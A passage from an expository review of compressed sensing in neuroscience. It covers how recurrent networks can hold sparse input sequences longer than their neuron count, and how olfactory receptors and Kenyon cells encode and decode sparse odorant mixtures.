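A bundle of nerve fibres has to carry many values at once. A network of neurons that feed back onto one another has a similar bottleneck in time, because it retains earlier inputs only in the present activity of its M neurons. Theorists found that this activity can hold a sequence of more than M steps if the inputs are sparse.

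An older theory of short-term memory relies on attractors, patterns of activity that a network settles into and sustains. An attractor can hold a word or a picture, but one constant pattern can't hold a series of events. In the early 2000s Jaeger, and separately Maass, Natschläger and Markram, proposed that a recurrent network could instead hold a sequence in activity that never settles. Each input sets off a ripple of activity, and other neurons reconstruct the inputs from the combined ripples.

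White, Lee and Sompolinsky, in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, analysed a linear version of this idea. Leaving out noise for now, its activity follows

x(n) = W·x(n−1) + v·s(n),

where s(n) is a single number that arrives at time step n, v is the list of M weights through which it reaches the neurons, and W is the M by M matrix of connections among them. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

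x(n) = v·s(n) + Wv·s(n−1) + W²v·s(n−2) + …

This has the form x = As, but the N variables are now the inputs at N successive moments. The column of A for the input k steps ago is W^k·v, the pattern that a single pulse leaves in the network after k steps. Inputs from different moments lie along different directions in the network's current activity.

Suppose two neurons have connections that rotate their activity by 120 degrees at each step, and v = (1, 0). The three latest inputs then lie along (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), the same directions as in the earlier example of three variables on two neurons. If there have been no other inputs and only one of the three was nonzero, L1 minimization recovers all three exactly. But the input from three steps ago lies along (1, 0) again, so no decoder could tell it from the present one. A useful network needs directions that take much longer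 to repeat, and it has to let old inputs fade.

### Jaeger's limit of M time steps

Jaeger proved in 2001 that a network of this kind has a fixed limit on its total memory. White and colleagues give a short derivation, which assumes that the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated across time steps. For each delay k, a readout neuron estimates the input s(n−k) as a weighted sum of the M activities. The memory function m(k) is the average product of the true input and this estimate. It is 1 if the readout is perfect and 0 if the network has kept nothing about that input.

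Write p_k for the column W^k·v, and C for the covariance matrix of the activity, which without noise is the sum of p_k·p_kᵀ over all k. With the best possible readout weights, m(k) = p_kᵀ·C⁻¹·p_k. Adding up over all delays gives

Σ_k m(k) = trace(C⁻¹ · Σ_k p_k·p_kᵀ) = trace(C⁻¹·C) = M.

The total is the same for every W and v, as long as C has an inverse. (When it doesn't, the total is the number of linearly independent columns. *Memory of Recurrent Networks* points out that many published numerical estimates disagree with this exact result.) In a delay line, each neuron passes its value to the next, so m(k) = 1 for each of the latest M inputs and 0 for everything older. Other networks spread the same total more thinly over more inputs, but none can give a good linear estimate of many more than M inputs.

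The derivation assumes only that the inputs are uncorrelated and the readout is linear, so the inputs don't have to be Gaussian. If they are Gaussian, the best estimate of them from a linear network is itself linear, so the limit applies to every decoder. A sparse sequence can also be uncorrelated, and then the sum rule still limits any linear readout of it, but a nonlinear decoder can exceed that limit.

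In the two-neuron network with three inputs, C is 3/2 times the identity matrix, so m(k) is 2/3 for each input and the total is 2, the number of neurons. Least squares returned the same 2/3 earlier for a variable whose true value was 1, while L1 minimization returned 1 and would do so whichever of the three inputs was the nonzero one.

### Compressed sensing of the past

In *Short-term memory in neuronal networks through dynamical compressed sensing* (2010), Ganguli and Sompolinsky used L1 minimization to reconstruct the past input of a linear network from its present state. They note that many natural signals are sparse in some basis, such as human speech in a wavelet basis, but they analyze sequences that are zero at most time steps.

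The matrices that such a network produces differ from those of ordinary compressed sensing in ways that make recovery harder. The input sequence extends infinitely far into the past, so A has infinitely many columns. A fraction f of all past inputs is nonzero, which is always too many for exact recovery, so even the latest input is recovered with some error. The columns also shrink with age, because activity in a stable network must decay, and a decoder has to pick out faint old inputs among strong recent ones. The columns are also correlated, since each is the previous one multiplied by W, whereas the standard theory assumes independent random columns.

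The correlations made exact analysis too difficult, so Ganguli and Sompolinsky removed them by replacing A with a matrix of independent Gaussian entries whose variance in column k is ρ^k, with ρ slightly below 1. This "annealed approximation" keeps the infinitely long input history and the decay. It corresponds to a hypothetical network whose response to a pulse fades at the right rate but jumps to an unrelated pattern at every step. They set ρ = e^(−1/(τM)), so τ measures how long the network retains its inputs, in units of M steps. With τ = 1 and 500 neurons, the squared length of a column falls by a factor of e every 500 steps.

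For large networks, they could then calculate how the decoder reconstructs each past input. As in ordinary compressed sensing below the boundary, the decoder in effect applies a soft threshold to the true value plus Gaussian noise, but here both the noise and the threshold depend on the input's age. For an input t·M steps old, the standard deviation of the noise grows as e^(t/(2τ)) and the threshold as e^(t/τ). Because the threshold grows faster, the decoder returns zero for nearly every input beyond a certain age.

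The memory curve is the average squared error as a function of an input's age. When the nonzero inputs are +1 or −1, the curve starts low and levels off at f, the error of a decoder that always answers zero. They define the network's memory span as the age at which the curve reaches f/2. For small f at a fixed τ, the error for the most recent input is of order f², which is never zero but is small even relative to f.

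The span depends on τ, and each f has a best τ. If τ is too small, inputs fade too soon. If it is too large, very old inputs stay strong and interfere with newer ones. Sparser sequences cause less interference, so they allow a larger τ. At the best τ, the span already exceeds M steps when one input in ten is nonzero, and it grows without limit as f shrinks.

### Four times the number of neurons, or twenty-two?

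In one simulation, Ganguli and Sompolinsky compressed a sequence of 5,000 steps with f = 0.01, or about 50 nonzero inputs, to 500 measurements using an annealed matrix with τ = 1. The reconstruction contained errors but correlated well with the true sequence up to an age of about 2,000 steps, four times the number of measurements. If each step lasted 10 milliseconds, that would be 20 seconds.

Their theory seems to allow much longer spans. As f goes to zero, the best achievable span grows in proportion to M/(f log(1/f)), which is the scaling law for the phase boundary, M ≈ f·N·log(1/f), solved for the sequence length N. At f = 0.01, this expression is about 22M.

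Most of the gap comes from the choice of τ. The scaling law assumes the best τ for each f, while the simulation kept τ at 1. At that setting, an input shrinks to 14% of its original strength after 4M steps and to about one part in 60,000 after 22M. The network also has unused capacity. The squared strengths of all the past inputs it carries add up to about fτM, equivalent to only five inputs at full strength in a network of 500 neurons. A larger τ would slow the decay and use more of that capacity.

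The figure of 22 is also less firm because it comes from a scaling law, which leaves out the constant factor. Donoho and Tanner's formula includes that factor and allows a sequence of about 17M steps at f = 0.01, but it assumes that nothing fades and that nothing came before the sequence. Real memories fade and contain traces of earlier input, so their span at f = 0.01 is probably well short of 22M. The factor of four comes from a single easy case and shows only that a sequence can exceed the limit of M by a fair margin.

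### Why orthogonal networks work

All of this concerns an imaginary network. To get a real one, Ganguli and Sompolinsky set W = √ρ·O, where O is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the pattern of activity without changing its length. The factor √ρ shrinks the pattern slightly at each step. They ran L1 minimization on the states of such networks and compared the errors with those predicted by the annealed theory. The errors differed slightly for small τ, but the differences faded as τ grew, and the best memory spans matched closely.

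Ganguli and Sompolinsky had no explanation for how well the theory predicted the memory curves, which they call an "intriguing puzzle". The theory leaves out correlations between the columns of the matrix. But when they sampled columns from both kinds of matrix, with 200 neurons and 3,000 time steps, these correlations were much stronger in the orthogonal networks and varied from one network to the next.

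They could explain why other networks do worse by looking at the eigenvalues of W, which determine how fast the different components of the activity shrink. For a large random orthogonal matrix multiplied by √ρ, the eigenvalues all have magnitude √ρ and are spread evenly around a circle. Every component therefore fades at the same slow rate, and the columns continue to spread across all M dimensions for about τM steps. If the entries of W are instead independent Gaussian numbers, the eigenvalues fill the whole disk inside the circle, and half of them are less than 71% as large as the largest. After ten steps, their components have shrunk to about 3% or less relative to the slowest-fading one. After 100 steps, nine tenths of all components have shrunk below 1% on the same scale. Older inputs are then squeezed into a few dimensions, where no decoder can separate them. White and colleagues had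 already found in simulations with linear readouts that the memory of such networks does not grow in proportion to their size.

A feedforward network of M neurons cannot hold a sequence longer than M because activity moves through it in one direction and leaves after at most M steps, as in a delay line. *Memory traces in dynamical systems* (Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky, 2008) had shown that for Gaussian inputs no recurrent network can outperform an equivalent feedforward one, at least for times up to M steps. A delay line stores each of the latest M inputs in its own orthogonal direction, which is ideal when every input matters. When inputs are sparse, most of those directions hold a zero at any given moment. A recurrent network can reuse the same M dimensions for older inputs, with some interference.

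### Guarantees for real networks

Ganguli and Sompolinsky's case rested on an approximation and on simulations. Charles, Yap and Rozell (2013), in *Short Term Memory Capacity in Networks via the Restricted Isometry Property*, proved a result for the actual network, correlations included. They start from the observation that an orthogonal network performs a kind of Fourier analysis. Each eigenvalue has the form e^(iω), so the corresponding component of the activity rotates at its own frequency ω. At time n it holds, up to a constant,

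Σ_k s(n−k)·e^(iωk),

which is the Fourier coefficient of the input's history at that frequency. If the frequencies are random, the network takes a random sample of the spectrum of its own past. This is close to the case that Candès and Romberg had studied, and a similar condition decides which signals it works for.

Charles and colleagues assume that a history of N steps has K nonzero coefficients in some orthonormal basis, which can be time itself or a set of wavelets. If the input weights drive every frequency equally, and

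M ≥ C · (K/δ²) · μ² · log⁴(N) · log(1/η),

then with probability at least 1 − η the compression changes the squared length of every K-sparse history by at most a fraction δ. Here C is an unspecified constant and μ is the coherence between the chosen basis and Fourier waves. Applied to the difference between two histories, which can have twice as many nonzero coefficients, the same property keeps distinct sparse histories apart, and L1 minimization can then recover them reliably. For brief events or wavelets μ is small. For a history made up of a few steady sine waves μ² is of order N, and the guarantee again needs more neurons than time steps, because most of the network's frequencies miss the signal.

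The result shows that M can grow in proportion to K and only slowly with N, so N can far exceed M for long enough sequences. The bound is of little use for networks of realistic size, because even with C and all the other factors set to 1, a sequence with a single nonzero input would have to last about 5,500 steps before the required M dropped below N. Charles and colleagues mention a conjecture that log N could replace log⁴ N, which would make the bound much more useful.

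Their simulations do better than the theorem guarantees. In one noiseless simulation, a sequence of 480 steps built from 24 wavelets drove a network of 100 neurons, and L1 minimization recovered all 480 values from the final state. By the exact form of Donoho and Tanner's limit, 100 independent random measurements of 480 values are enough to recover about 25 active variables, so this network did about as well as an ideal random matrix. In tests with sequences of 1,000 steps and slight noise, recovery was nearly perfect over a wide range of settings when the sequences were built from brief events or wavelets, but much worse when they were built from cosine waves.

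For endless inputs, Charles and colleagues gave every eigenvalue a magnitude q below 1 and asked how many past steps a decoder should try to recover. Older inputs that the decoder ignores act as noise on the ones it recovers, but reaching too far back uses its limited measurements on inputs that have left almost no trace, so there should be a best length in between. They tested this on 50 networks of 500 neurons with q = 0.999, the same rate of decay as τ = 1 in Ganguli and Sompolinsky's example. The input lasted 8,000 steps and had 400 nonzero values. The error was smallest when the decoder tried to recover about the last 4,000 steps, eight times the number of neurons. However, the error was measured against the faded version of the input, and an input 4,000 steps old has faded to 2% of its strength, so mistakes about old inputs add very little to the error.

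Brains usually receive many inputs at once. *Distributed Sequence Memory of Multidimensional Inputs in Recurrent Networks* (Charles, Yin and Rozell, 2016) extended the theorem to L input streams that enter the same network through different random weights. The history then contains N·L values, and the number of neurons again has to grow in proportion to K, now multiplied by log⁵(NL). K is the number of active coefficients across all the streams, so a pattern that spans several streams can count as one. In simulations with 40 streams and 100 time steps, networks with fewer than 4,000 neurons recovered the 4,000 input values when the inputs were sparse in time or in wavelets. For inputs sparse in cosine waves, the error stayed near 100%.

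They also treated streams that are always active and are all mixtures of the same R underlying signals. For these, M has to exceed a multiple of R·(N + μ²L), again with logarithmic factors, where μ now measures how much the underlying signals resemble Fourier waves. With two underlying signals, 100 steps, 40 streams and μ = 1, R·(N + μ²L) is 280, against 4,000 values in the full history. The saving comes from the overlap between streams. Because this bound still grows with N, only the guarantee for sparse inputs covers a sequence with more steps than there are neurons.

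Charles and colleagues compare the sparse case to chunking, in which people remember more items by grouping them into familiar units. A sequence that matches one element of the basis takes up as much of the network's capacity as a single item, however many time steps it covers. They don't test this analogy against data on human memory.

### Noise

Noise is the most serious difficulty. It enters the network at every step, and a network that preserves old inputs also preserves old noise. White and colleagues added noise of variance σ² to each neuron at each step. Their input had variance 1 and entered through a weight vector v of unit length. In a large orthogonal network with small fixed σ², the memory function for a linear readout falls below one half after at most about 1/(eσ²) steps. At σ² = 0.01 this limit is 37 steps, and adding neurons doesn't raise it. The memory span grows in proportion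 to the number of neurons M only if σ² shrinks as 1/M.

Part of this comes from holding the total strength of the input fixed, which leaves each neuron in a larger network with a smaller share of it. If every neuron instead received the input at full strength, its activity would grow with the size of the network, because a network with a span of order M adds up inputs over that many steps. Real neurons have a maximum firing rate. For networks whose neurons saturate, Ganguli and colleagues found that memory cannot exceed the order of √M steps, so a million neurons could hold at most on the order of a thousand steps.

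These calculations don't cover sparse inputs with a nonlinear decoder, which might tolerate more noise. Ganguli and Sompolinsky assumed negligible noise and left the noisy case for later. The error bound of Charles and colleagues includes noise, which builds up because the slow decay that gives the network a long memory also preserves noise from earlier steps. In the worst case, the contributions of successive steps add up to q/(1 − q) times the largest single contribution, which is a factor of 999 at q = 0.999. If the noise is independent from step to step, its accumulated standard deviation at the same q is about 22 times that of a single step.

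### Does the wiring have to be exact?

An orthogonal matrix seems unlikely to arise among real neurons. Ganguli and Sompolinsky reply that a network running in continuous time could produce one if its connections were antisymmetric, so that whenever one neuron excites another, the second inhibits the first with equal strength. That is still a demanding rule, since no two neurons can excite each other.

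Charles and colleagues show that their guarantee holds for networks with different patterns of connections. It holds for a network split into pairs of neurons with no connections between pairs, as long as each pair rotates at its own random frequency. It also holds for some networks of tightly connected groups with a few neurons that reach all the others. Random input weights increase the number of neurons required by another factor of log N, and performance worsens gradually as the eigenvectors of W move away from right angles. But networks in which every connection has the same strength in both directions are a poor choice, because their eigenvalues are real and the activity doesn't rotate at different frequencies.

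All these designs still need eigenvalues of nearly equal magnitude just below 1, which is harder to achieve as the network grows. With τ = 1, the magnitude must be about 0.999 for 500 neurons and 0.99995 for 10,000. A component slightly above 1 grows without limit, and one at 0.999 in the larger network fades 20 times faster than it should. White and colleagues tested a different kind of damage by deleting neurons from orthogonal networks. Memory declined only mildly if they retrained the readout weights afterwards, but substantially if they did not.

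Other work suggests that networks can have long memory without fine tuning. *Emergence of robust memory manifolds* (2021) describes a mechanism that lets generic networks, including small ones, hold continuous values for much longer than the response time of their parts. That mechanism would help to keep a quantity steady, which is a different task from keeping a long series of inputs distinct.

### Who reads the memory?

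No one has identified a circuit in the brain that runs L1 minimization over past inputs. Ganguli and Sompolinsky use the method as a theoretical tool for measuring what the network's state contains, and write that they are not suggesting that brains run it. They add that neural circuits could, in theory, perform L1 minimization. Charles and colleagues used such a circuit, the thresholding network described earlier, to decode their 480-step example.

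That circuit needs 480 neurons to read out 480 past inputs, and a delay line of 480 neurons would have stored the same inputs directly, without decoding. The compressed memory saves neurons only if many such memories share one decoder, or if later stages can use the compressed state as it is. Charles and colleagues favour the second possibility, because the property they prove also supports tasks such as detection and classification directly on the network's state. Timing is also a problem, because the thresholding circuit takes a while to settle and the state it is reading changes with every new input.

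The decoder also has to know the columns W^k·v. Charles and colleagues cite Isely and colleagues as evidence that a brain could learn such a dictionary from compressed signals alone. Nonnegative inputs may make decoding easier, since Ganguli and Sompolinsky report that memory improved dramatically in simulations with such inputs.

### Evidence from behaviour and recordings

The evidence so far is theory and simulation. Neither Ganguli and Sompolinsky nor Charles and colleagues compared their memory curves with recordings from animals. They also chose their recurrent weights rather than training them, so their results don't show whether a network trained on a memory task would learn orthogonal recurrent weights.

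Comparisons with human memory have mostly concerned the rival account, in which steady activity holds each item. *Fundamental bound on the persistence and capacity of short-term memory* (Koyluoglu, Pertzov and colleagues, 2017) found that information stored directly in such activity degrades differently from human recall, and that a brain could store it much more faithfully by first encoding it suitably. This counts against the simplest version of the rival account but hardly favours compressed sensing, because compression removes redundancy, which codes usually add to protect information from noise.

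A direct test would present an animal with random sequences of brief events and vary how often the events occur. If a recurrent network stores the events as Ganguli and Sompolinsky describe, its memory should reach further back when events are rarer. A nonlinear decoder that exploits sparsity should also recover older events from the recorded activity than any linear readout can, because the sum rule limits a linear readout's total memory capacity to the number of neurons recorded.

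## Smell: encoding many odorants with few receptor types

Smell is the clearest case of a sense with more variables than sensors. The variables are the concentrations of odorants, the airborne molecules that make up smells. *A Robust Feedforward Model of the Olfactory System* (Zhang and Sharpee, 2016) gives 10,000 as the most commonly cited number of odorants that humans can perceive. *Disorder and the neural representation of complex odors* (Krishnamurthy, Hermundstad et al., 2017) suggests that billions may exist, compared with about 300 receptor types in humans and 1,000 in mice. Fruit flies have only about 50. A mouse's nose contains over 10 million receptor neurons (Teşileanu et al., 2019), but they belong to about 1,000 types, and neurons of the same type repeat the same measurement.

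Natural smells are also sparse. Food odours typically contain 3 to 40 kinds of molecule, so even a complex one usually activates no more than 40 of the 10,000 variables.

### Receptors as measurements

Most receptor types are broadly tuned, meaning that each responds to many odorants, and each odorant activates many types. Over a limited range of concentrations, the response x_i of receptor type i is roughly a sum of the odorant concentrations s_j, each weighted by the receptor's sensitivity A_ij to odorant j. The table of sensitivities is therefore a measurement matrix, and broad tuning provides the mixing that compressed sensing needs.

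In smell, experimenters can measure the matrix by presenting one odorant at a time, whereas theorists had to assume one for fibre bundles and memory networks. In *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors* (2022), the published version of the 2017 preprint, Krishnamurthy, Hermundstad and colleagues used Hallem and Carlson's recordings of 24 fly receptor types responding to 110 odorants. They simulated mixtures by choosing K odorants at random, giving each a random concentration and adding up the measured responses. Using L1 minimization, they recovered the 110 concentrations from the 24 responses almost perfectly for 67% of mixtures of up to five odorants, and there are more than 100 million such mixtures.

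An ideal matrix would not do much better than the fly's. The fly data have nearly the same ratio of measurements to values as the earlier 480-step memory example, where the limit was one active variable for every four measurements. With 24 receptor types, the limit is about six odorants, and such a small system begins to fail well before reaching it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues confirmed by simulation that the fly's matrix performs nearly as well as a random Gaussian one. The fly's matrix also did much better than an artificial matrix in which each receptor responded to only five odorants. Weak responses helped too, although keeping only the strongest 20% to 30% of responses preserved most of the benefit.

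They also shuffled which receptor gave which response to which odorant, and recovery was just as good. They conclude that only the overall distribution of sensitivities matters. But the preprint reports that when they shuffled only the receptor labels or only the odorant labels, one shuffle improved recovery and the other worsened it, and the two effects cancelled out. So the fly's receptors do have some structure that affects recovery, even if its net effect in this data set is close to zero.

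### Recovering a mixture by elimination

Krishnamurthy and colleagues used L1 minimization to show that the receptors carry the information, but they do not claim that flies use it. Circuits that perform L1 minimization need time to settle. *Simultaneous detection and estimation in olfactory sensing* reports that rodents can perform many olfactory tasks within about a tenth of a second, the length of a single sniff.

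Zhang and Sharpee proposed a circuit that recovers a mixture in one pass. In its basic form, each odorant is either present or absent, and each receptor type either responds to it or doesn't. All the neurons of one receptor type send their axons to the same cluster of nerve endings, a glomerulus. In the model, a glomerulus becomes active if at least one odorant that its receptor type responds to is present (a logical OR). The next layer has one neuron for each odorant. This neuron receives input from exactly the glomeruli that its odorant activates, and it fires only if all of them are active (a logical AND).

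The circuit works by elimination. If a glomerulus is silent, none of the odorants that activate it can be present, and their neurons in the next layer stay silent too. Suppose odorant 1 activates glomeruli a and b, odorant 2 activates b and c, and odorant 3 activates a and c. When only odorant 1 is present, c is silent, which rules out the other two. When odorants 1 and 2 are both present, all three glomeruli are active and the circuit wrongly indicates odorant 3 as well. Without noise, such false positives are the only errors the circuit makes, as long as every odorant activates at least one glomerulus.

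How often such errors occur depends on the wiring. Suppose each receptor type responds to each odorant with probability p. A given glomerulus rules out a given absent odorant if it responds to that odorant (probability p) and to none of the K odorants that are present (probability (1 − p)^K). The circuit reports the absent odorant only if none of the M glomeruli rules it out, so the probability of a false detection is very nearly

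p_false = [1 − p(1 − p)^K]^M.

If p is too small, few glomeruli can rule out any particular odorant. If p is too large, the odorants that are present activate almost every glomerulus, leaving too few silent ones to rule out the absent odorants. The best value, p = 1/(K + 1), depends only on K, the number of odorants in the mixture.

With 10,000 odorants, 500 glomeruli and 15 odorants present, the best p is 1/16 and the formula gives a p_false of about six in a million. That is about one false odorant in every 16 mixtures. With 30 odorants present, the formula gives about 23 false odorants per mixture, even with the best p for the new K.

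Identifying which 15 of 10,000 odorants are present takes at least 160 binary measurements. By the same formula, Zhang and Sharpee's circuit needs about 380 glomeruli to average one false odorant per mixture. For a fixed ratio of true to false detections, they show that the number of glomeruli required approaches 1.88 times the theoretical minimum as mixtures become very sparse. The circuit performs poorly on dense mixtures: if a tenth of all odorants are present, it needs more glomeruli than there are odorants to reach even five true detections for each false one. In a test with 1,000 odorants and 500 glomeruli, it made fewer errors than a standard L1 program on very sparse mixtures but more on denser ones, where the L1 program needed more iterations.

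### What the elimination circuit accounts for

Zhang and Sharpee's circuit tolerates some kinds of damage. If half the glomeruli are always active, they can't help rule out odorants, but the other half work as before. With 1,000 glomeruli and 15 odorants, this is the same as the 500-glomerulus case above, where false detections are still rare. Fleischmann and colleagues had already created a similar situation in mice by making most of the receptor neurons express a single receptor type. Acetophenone, that receptor's odorant, then activated half the glomeruli. The mice could still detect other odours when acetophenone was present, and they were only moderately worse at telling odours apart.

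Removing glomeruli has a similar effect. Zhang and Sharpee calculate that, for mixtures of fewer than ten odorants and with p at roughly 0.05, a mouse would need only 200 to 300 glomeruli, or about 20% of the total. This agrees with experiments in which rodents could still discriminate odours and simple mixtures after most of their glomeruli were removed or disabled. But if a glomerulus wrongly stays silent, the circuit misses every odorant that should activate it, unless neurons in the next layer can fire when most, but not all, of their inputs are active. Lowering the threshold of these neurons allows this but causes more false detections.

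The experiments only required the animals to tell a few odours apart, which is much easier than recovering the contents of a mixture. Many other models would also pass this test.

Each neuron in the circuit's second layer connects to the glomeruli that one odorant activates. These neurons correspond to Kenyon cells in an insect's mushroom body, a structure involved in learning and memory, or to neurons in a mammal's olfactory cortex. The circuit therefore predicts that the share of glomeruli that respond to an odorant matches the share that connect to a Kenyon cell. In flies, about 9% of glomeruli respond strongly to a given odorant, and a Kenyon cell connects to between 6.5% and 12.5% of them. In locusts, both shares are about one half. Jortner, Farivar and Laurent (2007), in *A Simple Connectivity Scheme for Sparse Coding in an Olfactory System*, had been surprised to find that locust Kenyon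 cells connect to so many of their possible inputs.

These matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model requires each Kenyon cell to connect to the right glomeruli, and the percentages could match even if it connected to the wrong ones. The inferred mixture sizes are also odd. If p = 1/(K + 1), the locust's 50% implies a sense of smell adapted to single odorants, although food odours contain at least three. For the fly, Zhang and Sharpee infer mixtures of about ten odorants. But with K = 10 and only 50 glomeruli, their formula gives a false detection rate of 17% even at the best p. In a world of 1,000 odorants, a fly would detect the ten that were present and about 166 that were not. The circuit suits a mouse, which has 1,000 receptor types, much better than a fly.

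### Receptors that saturate

Standard compressed sensing assumes that each measurement is a linear sum. But receptor neurons have a maximum firing rate, and once they are close to it, adding more odorant hardly changes their response. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that their linear sums are reasonable only when the receptors are far from saturation, so their 67% figure may not apply to strong odours.

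Recovery doesn't require linear responses. Zhang and Sharpee's circuit works even though a single odorant is enough to saturate the glomeruli it activates. Zhang and Sharpee also extend the circuit to graded responses of the form x_i = g(A_i1·s_1 + … + A_iN·s_N), where g is any increasing function. For each glomerulus, a decoder can invert g and divide by the sensitivity to odorant j to get an upper limit on that odorant's concentration, g⁻¹(x_i)/A_ij. The smallest of these limits is the estimate.

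Si et al. (2019), in *Structured Odorant Response Patterns across a Complete Olfactory Receptor Neuron Population*, found that the receptor neurons of fly larvae do follow one fixed curve. Each neuron's response to any odorant rose with concentration along the same curve, and only the sensitivity differed from one odorant to another. A decoder that knows the curve can undo it, except where the curve is nearly flat. There, large differences in concentration produce differences in response that are smaller than the noise. (Real mixtures may also depart from a simple sum before the curve applies.)

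Saturation therefore changes which matrix is best. Suppose a receptor is either active or silent, and mixtures contain 15 odorants. If the receptor responds to half of all odorants, nearly every mixture activates it, so its activity carries almost no information. It carries the most information when half of all mixtures activate it, which happens if it responds to about 4.5% of odorants. *Receptor arrays optimized for natural odor statistics* (Zwicker, Murugan and Brenner, 2016) also finds that each receptor in an array should respond to half of the odours an animal encounters, and that the responses of different receptors should be uncorrelated. Zhang and Sharpee's optimum for 15 odorants is slightly higher, at 1/16, or 6.25%, so that 62% of mixtures activate each glomerulus. Their decoder can rule out odorants only with silent glomeruli, and a silent glomerulus rules out more odorants if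 it responds to more of them.

In *Statistical properties of the optimal sensitivity matrix for compressed sensing with nonlinear sensors*, Qin, Li, Tang and Tu (2019) gave a fuller analysis with graded receptors and odorants that vary widely in concentration. They looked for the sensitivities that would let a small number of saturating receptors carry the most information about sparse mixtures. They found that the best sensitivity matrix is sparse. Its nonzero values roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve, so a few sensitivities are much larger than the rest. This spread makes sense if odorants differ greatly in concentration, because some receptors will be within their useful range at any concentration. They also found that a receptor can carry more information if some odorants inhibit it, because its response can then rise or fall from its resting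 level.

Receptors in a sparse matrix can still be broadly tuned, since a receptor that responds to 4.5% of 10,000 odorants responds to 450 of them. The best degree of sparsity also depends on the model. In *Convergent motifs of early olfactory processing are recapitulated by layer-wise efficient coding*, del Castillo et al. (2026) included saturation and substantial neural noise. The sensitivities that carried the most information again included some zeros and had a broad distribution, but most receptors responded to most odorants, far more than a scheme with roughly one receptor per odorant would require. Because del Castillo et al. had not built broad tuning into the model, they argue that it is an advantage in itself and not just a by-product of how molecules bind to receptors.

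Qin et al. consider a log-normal distribution of sensitivities consistent with existing experiments, while Si et al. describe the sensitivities they measured as a power law. Both distributions are broad, and they are often hard to tell apart in samples of ordinary size. Either would fit the idea that receptors need a wide range of sensitivities, but binding chemistry could produce a similar spread on its own, so the spread doesn't show that evolution selected the receptors for compressed sensing.

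Receptor neurons can also avoid saturation by adapting. According to Kadakia and Emonet (2019), in *Front-end Weber-Fechner gain control enhances the fidelity of combinatorial odor coding*, many fly receptor neurons reduce their gain in inverse proportion to the average strength of the odour. Doubling the background halves the response to a given increase in odorant, so the neurons respond to relative changes and stay on the steep part of their response curve. To test whether this helps recovery, they generated responses with the full nonlinear curve but gave the L1 decoder only a straight-line approximation around the current background. Adaptation made it easier to identify an odour despite background smells and rapid changes in intensity. A linear decoder matrix can therefore be good enough if the receptors keep adapting, although the decoder has to know the background they have adapted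 to.

In the fly's antennal lobe, the next stage of processing, inhibitory neurons further correct the responses by scaling down each glomerulus's output according to the total activity of all glomeruli. This makes responses less correlated across glomeruli. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' 2017 analysis, L1 minimization could recover mixtures of up to seven odorants two thirds of the time with this scaling, compared with up to five without it. To keep the problem linear, they scaled the responses to each odorant separately and then added them up, whereas a real antennal lobe scales the response to the whole mixture. In the 2022 version, they say that the estimate is probably too optimistic.

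### Expansion onto many sparsely firing cells

After the bottleneck, the olfactory system spreads its signals over a much larger population of neurons. In the fly, 50 glomeruli send their output to about 2,500 Kenyon cells. *A Theory of Capacity and Sparse Neural Encoding* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2021) cites recordings in which an odour activated 59% of the neurons that carry signals out of the glomeruli but only 6% of the Kenyon cells. In rodents, the olfactory cortex has roughly a thousand times as many neurons as there are glomeruli, and about 10% of these neurons respond to any one odorant.

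David Marr suggested a purpose for this arrangement in his 1969 theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in learning movements. Incoming fibres there contact a vast number of small granule cells, each with only a few inputs, and the granule cells contact the large Purkinje cells that send out the result. Marr proposed that each granule cell responds to a particular combination of active inputs. Similar input patterns then activate sets of granule cells that overlap less than the inputs do, so a Purkinje cell can learn to respond to one pattern and not to another. For example, suppose each granule cell has four inputs and fires only when all four are active, and two patterns share 80% of their active fibres. A cell that fires for one pattern will then fire for the other with a probability of about 0.8⁴, or 41%.

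Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal degrees of synaptic connectivity*, asked how many inputs each cell should have. They measured the dimension of the expanded activity as (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i², where the λ_i are the variances of the activity along its principal axes. This is 1 if all the variation lies along one axis and n if it is split equally among n axes. A higher dimension lets a downstream neuron learn more arbitrary distinctions with a simple weighted sum. With random connections, the dimension is greatest when each cell has only a few inputs, close to the numbers anatomists find, which are about four for granule cells and, according to *Evolving the olfactory system with machine learning* (2021), between four and ten for Kenyon cells.

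The best number of inputs per Kenyon cell is small but greater than one. If each cell copied a single glomerulus, there would be only 50 kinds of cell. With seven inputs, there are nearly 100 million possible combinations, and two randomly connected cells share only one input on average. With 25 inputs, they would share 12 or 13, and their responses would be much more alike. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues also found that denser wiring is better when learning can adjust the inputs, so having few connections is an advantage mainly when the wiring is fixed and random.

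*Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations* (Babadi and Sompolinsky, 2014) shows that random expansion also amplifies the slight variation between occurrences of the same odour or other stimulus. The sparser the firing in the expanded layer, the greater the amplification. Enlarging the layer helps only to a limited extent, because all its activity still derives from the same small number of inputs. If the connections instead reflect how stimuli are grouped, they reduce this variation, and very sparse firing becomes an advantage.

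Baldi and Vershynin studied how many random input patterns a layer of threshold neurons can map to freely chosen sparse outputs when its connections can be learned. Their result covers M inputs and P patterns, with each output neuron required to fire for a fraction q of the patterns. In large systems, such a mapping almost certainly exists if 2Pq·ln(P/M) is less than M, and almost certainly doesn't if it is greater. This is the same formula as Donoho and Tanner's limit for L1 minimization, with patterns in place of variables and Pq in place of K, and the proof uses their theorem. With 50 inputs and q = 6%, the limit is about 250 patterns, five times the number of inputs. This is only a rough guide for the fly, because the formula is exact only in the limit of large systems, the fly's system is small, and its Kenyon cells may not learn their input connections.

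### Recovering odorants or telling odours apart

Expansion could have two different functions. In Zhang and Sharpee's account, it undoes the compression, and an active Kenyon cell signals the presence of a particular odorant. In the tradition that began with Marr, the pattern of active cells only has to be distinct enough for the animal to learn that one smell means food and another means danger, so no single cell has to stand for an odorant. *What the odor is not* (2019) describes a similar division between models in which each odorant activates its own subset of neurons and models in which similar odors evoke similar activity.

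Krishnamurthy and colleagues' simulations support the second account. They labelled mixtures "appetitive" or "aversive" at random and trained a linear classifier to learn the labels. When the classifier was given the activity of the receptors or glomeruli, its performance fell towards chance as the number of mixtures grew, even though L1 minimization could recover many mixtures from the same activity. They then simulated Kenyon cells that each received input from eight randomly chosen glomeruli, with a threshold that let about 15% of the cells respond. With any 150 of these cells, the classifier could sort 230 mixtures almost perfectly. It did worse when the cells had more or fewer than eight inputs.

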